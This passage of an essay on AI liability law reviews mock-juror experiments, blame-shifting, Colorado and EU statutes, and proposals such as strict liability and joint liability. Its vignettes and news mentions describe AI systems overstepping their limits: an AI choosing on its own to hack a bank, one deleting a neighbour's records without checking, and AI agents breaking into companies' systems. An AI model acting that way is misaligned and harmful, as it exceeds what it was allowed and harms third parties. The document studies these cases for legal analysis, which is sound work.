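| User asks for money, developer had not tested enough | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| User orders the hack, AI described in two parts | 88.7 | 51.8 (language model), 56.7 (tool) | |
| User asks for money, AI described in two parts | 25.0 | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (tool) | |

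When the user ordered the hack, participants rated him the greater cause, although the AI carried it out and was closer to the harm. In an earlier experiment in which one human instructed another, people had generally picked the one who carried out the instruction. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an order and an AI as less free. But once the AI had chosen the means, letting it choose the goal as well barely changed the ratings.

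The third study, also with 160 recruits, reversed the roles. A human who decided to hack the bank after a vague request from an AI scored 92.7, while the AI had scored 79.5 in the same position. A human who ordered a hack scored 82.0, and an AI that ordered one scored 56.3. People therefore rated a human as more of a cause than an AI that did the same thing, even though they rated the AI higher than the user in the original story.

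### A careless developer and a divided AI

One group in the fourth study read that the developer's tests had shown the system could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer had released it anyway to beat competitors. Another group read that the developer had not tested the system enough. The two groups' ratings of the developer's causal role and blame did not differ significantly, although a lawyer might call the first developer reckless and the second merely negligent. The comparison is rough because the user was malicious only in the first story.

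Adding the careless developer reduced the non-malicious user's causal rating from 50.9 to 38.1 and left the AI's about the same. The story also said that this user had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised, which one might expect to raise his rating. However, the ratings came from separate groups who read slightly different stories, and the drop was only just statistically significant.

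The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack the bank, this split reduced the user's rating from 50.9 to 25.0. The paper also reports that the AI's rating fell from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone, and the average for the two parts was 73.5. The evidence that splitting the AI lowers the user's rating is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers the AI's.

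Participants did not simply apply the but-for test. When the user ordered the hack and the developer had ignored its test results, they rated the chance that the losses would have happened without the user at 58.8 out of 100, yet still gave him the highest causal rating of the three parties. They may have assumed that somebody else would have made the same request. A juror who reasons this way may struggle with a but-for instruction.

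### When jurors can no longer blame the AI

A real jury cannot assign fault to an AI system, because the system has no legal personality. Nguyen and colleagues designed an experiment to see what jurors do with the fault they would otherwise have assigned to it. They taught 199 American participants a simplified test for negligence and gave each of them two of four stories, all involving a loss of $100,000. In one story, a restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and the system deleted a neighbour's business records from a shared server. The others concerned a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan and a leaked manuscript.

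Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. They then learned that the AI could not bear legal fault, and divided the 100% again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of them. This was more common when the company had also contributed to the harm. Participants blamed the AI in about 40% of answers about the leaked manuscript and 37% of those about the deleted records, compared with 16% and 10% for the other two stories. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first". People who thought AI systems could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

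The manuscript story shows how the researchers measured shifts in blame. In it, an author emails an unpublished novel to an editor, who uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The AI company trains the system on the upload, other users retrieve long excerpts, and the author loses a $100,000 book deal. The first and last rows of this table show one participant's answers.

| | Author | Company | Editor | AI system |
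|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| If all three took it in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Under the first measure, the company should take the AI's entire 15%. The author's share is 15 points higher than it would be on that basis, and the editor's is 10 points higher. Under the second measure, everyone's share should grow in proportion, to its original figure divided by 0.85. The author's share is still 13.2 points higher than that, and the editor's is 3.8 points higher.

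This could cost the author a lot of money. Under comparative fault and several liability, if the editor cannot pay, the author would collect $30,000 from the company. The author would have collected $55,000 if the company had taken the AI's whole share, or about $47,000 if all three had taken it in proportion.

By the first measure, blame moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). It moved only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17. For the second measure, the researchers excluded two answers that had assigned the AI all the fault. Blame moved in 26 of the remaining 95 (27%).

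The 27% is better evidence than the 73% that jurors shift blame to victims and users. The 73% includes people who kept everyone's relative fault the same, and it shows a shift in blame only if the company should be held responsible for everything its AI does. Even the 27% may include people who would have changed their answers anyway, because no group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. But the researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers, which makes accidental changes less likely.

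The experiment also showed that jurors agree more about which party was more at fault than about how much fault each party bears. Participants said whether each party had contributed to the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. In the second round, the party with more of these factors received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when two parties had the same factors, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance.

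### Telling jurors what their percentages will cost

In the last round, Nguyen and colleagues told participants how their percentages would translate into damages, and an on-screen calculator showed the amounts. Some participants learned a rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence or joint liability for a defendant at least 51% at fault, while a comparison group learned only rules without a threshold.

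Across all four threshold rules, learning the rule increased the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a statistically significant effect. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, although the story did not say so.

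Nguyen and colleagues use these results to argue for joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause an indivisible harm. If jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, the victim could still collect that share from the company. In the manuscript example, the author would receive $75,000 instead of $30,000. They argue that jurors are unlikely to find an innocent company at fault just to help the victim. They also point out that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some environmental harms.

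The first argument is good but limited. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that joint liability would not restore what victims lose when jurors shift the blame to them. It also helps only if the jury finds the company at least slightly at fault.

The second argument is weaker. The stories did not say whether the user could pay, so participants had less reason to bring in the company than jurors who know the user is poor. Jurors in real trials also seem to respond to thresholds. Best and Donohue (2012), whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where doing so bars recovery than in states with pure comparative fault. Other differences between the states might explain that result, but it is in the same direction as the small effect in the experiment.

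### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes another way blame can shift to a human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had neglected maintenance and its designers had left the operators without the information they needed.

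Elish finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on that plane. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots had failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who takes the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous drug recommendation.

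Not every automated system has this effect. In the 1980s, software errors caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known.

Carro and Lagnado's results fit the Therac-25 better than the plane crash. The user who went shopping, their closest equivalent to a neglectful operator, received a much lower causal rating than the developer. But participants knew from the story that the developer had failed to test the system, whereas Elish is mainly concerned with the period after an accident when the public can see what the operator did but does not yet know what the company did. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment is closer to the crumple zone because blame moved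 to users, though some also moved to victims, whom Elish's concept does not cover.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of how people assign responsibility when nobody knows who made a mistake. About 1,800 participants judged a bank employee who worked on loans with either an AI system or another human, in a team that made a harmful error. They assigned the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI. The results suggest they did so because they thought the AI had less autonomy.

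The hacking studies may seem to contradict this because their participants were told explicitly that the AI had made the decision. People seem to hold whoever made the decision responsible and, when they aren't told who that was, to assume it was the human. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of legal decisions, supports this. As the AI's part in the decision grew, the human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. This is not very surprising, because the stories described how much authority the human had.

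### Doctors who overrule AI

In medical experiments, participants usually judge whether the doctor acted reasonably, not what share of the loss the doctor should bear. In a study of more than 1,300 people, participants judged radiologists more harshly for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

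Mock jurors' judgments also depend on when a doctor reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked both before and after. A hospital could therefore reduce its doctors' legal risk by having them read each scan before seeing the AI's opinion, though this takes more of their time.

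*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) used a story close to the dosing case, in which a cancer patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose. In the study, 1,202 American adults rated how reasonable the doctor was out of 7. When the system recommended a standard dose, the doctor's average rating was 5.45 for accepting it and 4.74 for rejecting it. When the system recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings were about the same, at 5.16 for accepting it and 5.03 for rejecting it. German adults and doctors also preferred doctors who accepted standard advice.

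These results are somewhat reassuring for doctors who worry that following an AI system will make them the easiest person to blame. They are less reassuring for the doctor in case 1, who approved a tenfold dose without checking it, because the doctor in the experiment considered the recommendation before deciding.

### From short stories to real juries

Vignettes let researchers measure how much fault mock jurors assign to an AI. Verdict forms do not record the AI's share, and most malpractice claims settle before a verdict. Researchers can also change one fact at a time, whereas two real accidents differ in many ways.

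A vignette leaves out much of what makes a real case difficult. Carro and Lagnado told participants in their studies as fact that the AI had chosen to hack the bank. In a trial, experts for each side might argue over whether the instruction, the model or the software around it was responsible. Online participants also usually answer alone, while jurors discuss the evidence and have to agree on a verdict. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with a university degree, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey chose to drop out, so the remaining participants were probably better at following instructions than an ordinary jury.

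The wording of a story, such as Carro and Lagnado's statement that the AI "took the initiative", can also affect the result. According to *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describing an AI system as an agent makes people hold the company that created it less responsible. A company's lawyers may therefore want to describe the system this way even in California, where AB 316 bars them from using its autonomy as a defence.

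The choice of which parties to ask about can also affect how people assign blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, which compared blame for superiors and subordinates, notes that people might blame someone more when they have nobody else to blame. The medical experiments asked only about the doctor, so they cannot show how much fault jurors would assign to the doctor if the developer were also a defendant.

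Effects that appear in different experiments, such as the importance of who made the choice, are the most likely to carry over to real trials. The exact percentages are much less reliable. No one could have predicted from vignette ratings that the jury in *Benavides* would assign 67% of the responsibility to the driver.

Nguyen and colleagues' experiment also didn't test how jurors divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer, which matters in the dosing case. In all four stories, one company had both developed and deployed the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues reason that separate companies can settle their shares by contract. But a contract with an insolvent developer is worth little to a hospital, and a patient who can collect only each party's own share needs to know how a jury would divide the fault. Neither this experiment nor the hacking studies included a dataset builder,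 so they cannot show whether jurors would assign one 10% of the fault, as the imagined jury did in case 1, or none.

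## Statutes, contracts and proposals for sharing liability

Legislators can settle some questions about fault in advance instead of leaving them to juries. Colorado has done this for discrimination by automated systems, and the European Union has done it for injuries from defective products, including software. Companies can also shift losses among themselves by contract, though this does not bind an injured person who never signed it.

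### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and health care. In lawsuits under the state's anti-discrimination laws, section 6-1-1707 requires the court to divide fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation", but lists no factors for doing so.

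The section does not help the patient in case 1, because an overdose is not discrimination. Suppose the same hospital uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, and the tool unlawfully marks down older ones. A court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 60% at fault and the hospital 40%, so the developer's share is $60,000. If the developer had sold the tool only for scheduling shifts, it would owe nothing under this section, because a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

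The tool must also have "materially influenced" the decision, meaning its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. This standard may be closer to material contribution than to a but-for test, because the statute's examples include ranking and scoring, which can influence a decision without determining it. A court might still read it as a but-for test.

The Colorado statute that repealed and replaced the state's AI Act creates no new joint liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so an applicant who could already collect the full award from one defendant probably still can. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) goes further than the text in stating that the statute rules out joint and several liability.

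The section also voids certain indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's liability. The developer cannot make the hospital promise to pay the developer's $60,000, and the hospital cannot pass its $40,000 to the developer. The section makes an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the tool for an unintended purpose. Both companies can still buy insurance.

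Some data suppliers may count as developers. The definition includes a company that makes a component intended for a covered system, unless somebody built it into the system without the company's knowledge. A firm that labels job applications for a hiring tool could qualify if a dataset counts as a component, but one that scrapes general web text would not.

Goodwin expects the ban on shifting liability to encourage both developers and deployers to test their systems, although the legislature dropped the 2024 Act's requirement to assess those systems. The statute also gives developers a reason to define intended uses narrowly, but a developer that advertises a tool for use in hiring is responsible for that use even if the manual forbids it.

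The statute is less clear about medical decisions. It exempts hospitals from most of its sections when they make such decisions, but not from section 6-1-1707. The sections they are exempt from include the one that defines "developer" and "deployer," terms that section 6-1-1707 relies on. A court will have to decide whether those definitions still apply when a patient accuses a hospital of discrimination.

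### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) applies to products, including software, that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer under the preamble, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024). Liability is strict, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

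If the dosing system in case 1 fell under the directive, the patient could sue the developer as its manufacturer. A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court can require the developer to present this evidence in an understandable form, and must consider the developer's trade secrets.

Several presumptions then help the patient. The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury. A tenfold dose would probably count as an obvious malfunction. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such defects. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.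 The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would fail in case 1, because a comparison with a reference table would have revealed the wrong doses.

The developer would owe the patient the same amount even though the hospital disabled the alert and the doctor gave approval without checking. Under Article 13, only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the developer's liability. If Florida had this rule, Tesla would have owed all $129 million of the compensatory damages in *Benavides* instead of about $43 million.

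The dataset builder may also be liable. A component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible", and its maker is liable if a defect in it made the finished product defective. But according to the preamble, information is not a product, so a court could exclude a table of labels. The builder would have a defence if the fault lay in the developer's design or instructions. The presumptions may not help the patient against the builder, because they link the product's defect to the injury but do not clearly link the labels to that defect. The patient might therefore still face the excess-share problem, but only against the builder.

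Liability under the directive is joint and several, and a company that pays can seek recourse from the others under national law. The directive lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to seek recourse from a small company that supplied defective software. No contract can limit what a company owes the injured person.

The directive covers only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used professionally. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not help them because it does not cover purely financial losses. The companies whose systems AI agents broke into in 2026 could not use it either.

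### Late national laws and a withdrawn directive

A directive requires governments to pass certain laws, and an injured person generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to comply, and many will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that Germany's parliament had passed its law in October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

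The national laws will also differ, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the directive permits. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions. It is less clear that the directive allows this, and a court may have to decide.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have given claimants access to evidence and a presumption that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. It could have helped the patient in case 1 sue the hospital, which the Product Liability Directive probably does not cover. Noto La Diega and Bezerra thought it too weak because claimants would still have had to prove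 fault. They also objected to its use of the AI Act's risk categories, because a person seeking compensation has already suffered the harm.

The break-ins by AI agents revived the debate. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) introduces an interview with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, said the AI Act was enough. Kokalari's argument does not address compensation, since the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not provide compensation for their victims.

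### Indemnities and liability caps

Companies can largely decide by contract who bears a loss, except where a statute forbids it. They can agree on an indemnity or on a cap on how much one can claim from the other.

The table uses the jury's findings in case 1, with joint and several liability. Everyone is solvent, and the patient collects the full $1,000,000 from the hospital, which then claims contribution from the others. The dataset builder's $100,000 and the doctor's $200,000 stay the same throughout the table.

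| Contract between the hospital and the developer | Developer bears | Hospital bears | Patient collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $300,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $50,000 cap on the hospital's claims against the developer | $50,000 | $650,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the developer | $0 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Developer indemnifies the hospital | $700,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

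The cap saves the developer money only because the patient sued the hospital. If the patient had collected from the developer instead, the developer would have recovered the others' shares and borne its own $300,000. An indemnity protects the developer whichever party the patient sues, but if the hospital is insolvent, the indemnity is worthless and the developer bears $500,000.

These terms also affect how careful each company is. A developer with an indemnity has less reason to test its model, unless the hospital insists on testing or demands a lower price. A large hospital group may be able to do either, but a small clinic may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

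The policy writer Dean Ball would give contracts a much larger role. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Ball imagines AI systems negotiating how a developer and a business customer share each risk. The developer might offer a florist generous protection and a hospital much less. In return for taking part, developers would receive a shield against tort claims. The price of a system would then reflect the risk of each use, and customers would benefit from knowing in advance what compensation they could expect.

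As a reader of Ball's essay objected, the hard question is what a careless developer owes to someone it has no contract with. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders. But the patient in case 1 takes no part in the negotiation, and both companies would save money by agreeing on a low amount. Legislators would have to set a minimum, which would bring back much of the dispute the contracts were supposed to avoid. Ball also accepts that this system alone probably could not cover catastrophes.

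### Strict liability or negligence

Most proposals for AI liability change who owes the patient money, and therefore who has a reason to prevent the harm. The next table applies them to case 1, using the jury's percentages and assuming the hospital is insolvent.

| Rule | Developer pays | Patient collects | Who gains a reason to take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the developer alone | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Developer |
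| Negligence with several liability | $300,000 | $600,000 | All four parties |
| Liability for the cheapest avoider, if that is the hospital | $0 | $0 | Hospital |
| Liability for the cheapest avoider, if that is the developer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Developer |
| Negligence with joint and several liability | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | All four, who must also consider whether the others can pay |
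| Negligence with several liability and a shield for the developer | $0 | $300,000 | Dataset builder, hospital and doctor |

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Weil, forthcoming 2027) argues for strict liability. The best reason for it is that a negligence claim succeeds only if someone can identify a precaution the developer should have taken. In case 1 that is easy, because the developer skipped a simple test. If it had run the test and still missed the error, a negligence claim could fail, but under strict liability the developer would still have to pay damages. It would therefore have a reason to look for precautions that no court would think of, or to delay a model it could not make safe. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) compares the rule to the one for owners of dangerous animals such as tigers.

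A narrower version, Rhode Island bill S0358, would make a developer liable for an injury to a non-user if the AI system's conduct would have been negligent or intentional in a human (AI Frontiers, *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, 2025). A pharmacist who recommended a tenfold dose would normally be negligent, so the developer in case 1 would probably have to pay. It would not have to pay for a mistake that a careful pharmacist could also have made.

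Kahn warns that strict liability could discourage open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for every failure of a dosing product may prefer to sell its own than to supply a start-up it cannot supervise. The hospital also has little reason to leave its alert on if the developer alone must pay. Letting the developer recover part of the loss from a careless hospital would largely fix this.

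Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because it takes account of a model's benefits to people who never pay the developer. It is also more flexible than product liability, which may not cover open-source releases or models that a company uses only internally. A negligence claim can cover both if the company was careless. In case 1, negligence gives all four parties a reason to take care. Its main drawback is that patients must bear their own losses when nobody was careless or they cannot prove that anyone was. Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine would help with proof, but a developer could still win by showing that it took reasonable care.

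Neither rule gives a company enough reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. A developer with $1 billion in assets loses the same $1 billion whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones, which could work if a smaller accident happens first.

Liability may also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, since their findings could become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society relies on these companies to discover the risks, and concludes that liability needs to be combined with pre-release regulation. AI Frontiers warns that judges without technical expertise will make decisions that shape the industry and that companies will face different rules in each state, and favors clear federal rules. Judges'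 lack of expertise is a stronger objection to negligence than to strict liability, which does not require a judge or jury to decide what a careful AI developer would have done.

### Whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi proposed placing the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody spends more on safety than necessary.

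In case 1, the hospital is the cheapest avoider if leaving the alert on costs nothing. But alerts interrupt doctors, and if false alarms cost each of 200 hospitals $1,000 a year in staff time, keeping the alerts on costs $200,000 a year in total. The developer's $500 test is then far cheaper. With the hospital insolvent, the patient receives $1,000,000 if the developer is held liable and nothing if the hospital is.

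Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff argued in 1972 that a court can ask which party is in the best position to compare these costs and act on the comparison, instead of calculating the costs itself. That makes the court's task easier, but choosing the party can still be difficult because the developer knows more about the model and the hospital knows more about its doctors.

The main objection to making only one party liable is that the best protection often requires action by more than one. Suppose a system would otherwise give 1,000 wrong doses. The developer's test catches 950 of them, and the hospital's alert catches 45 of the other 50. If only the developer is liable, the hospital may switch off the alert, and 45 more wrong doses would reach patients. The developer could require the alert by contract, but it would have to check that every hospital complied.

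### Joint liability or protection for developers

Joint liability along the chain protects the patient if a company becomes insolvent, and it gives the developer a reason to ask whether the hospital is insured and how it uses the system. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that it could also help when jurors shift fault to a user who cannot pay, because victims could still collect that share of the damages from others in the chain.

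The objection to joint liability is that a dataset builder may have to pay part of a hospital's share of the damages, even if it never chose to deal with that hospital. If this happened often, small builders might be unable to afford insurance, and only a few large suppliers might remain. The EU directive limits this problem by imposing joint liability only on companies that are themselves liable for the defective product.

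Some proposals instead protect developers when somebody else misuses their systems. The best argument for this is that the developer of a general-purpose model may have no way of knowing about a particular use, while the deployer chose it. Colorado's limit on unintended uses follows this reasoning. According to AI Frontiers, California's SB 813 proposed a different rule, which would protect developers that met standards set by outside organisations. Ball suggests two compromises. One is a similar safe harbour, and the other limits developers' liability in exchange for their accepting a central regulator.

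A rule shielding developers from liability for misuse should not matter in case 1, because the doctor used the dosing system for its intended purpose. But the developer might argue that turning off the alert was misuse. If that argument succeeded and the hospital were insolvent, the patient would collect only $300,000. The developer would also have less reason to test the doses, even though its carelessness was a but-for cause of the overdose. A fair rule would protect a developer from liability for other people's misuse without excusing its own breach.

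The effectiveness of a safe harbour based on standards depends on how good the standards are. If they required checking doses against a reference table, the developer in case 1 would not qualify and would still owe $300,000. If they required only a written safety plan, the developer could qualify without checking any doses.

### Federal liability proposals

Several American proposals from the autumn of 2026 would make it easier to sue developers. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, presented the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties bring such suits (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the bill as draft legislation. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks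 on their own.

An earlier Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it could have displaced Colorado's statute. A federal duty of care would settle whether the remote developer in case 1 owes the patient a duty. The patient would still have to prove breach and causation unless the law changed those rules too.

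The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These evaluators could reduce the problem Ramakrishnan identifies, because a developer could not avoid learning about a danger by choosing not to investigate it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and Congress had not passed it by early December 2026.

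The SAFE AI Act's liability rule seems better suited to agents that break into computer systems than to case 1. The patient is a third party and nobody intended the tenfold dose, but the model only recommended it and a doctor approved it. If a court counted the recommendation as an action against the patient, the developer would have to pay and would have a strong reason to test the model's dose recommendations. Otherwise the patient would have to rely on negligence or product liability, as now.
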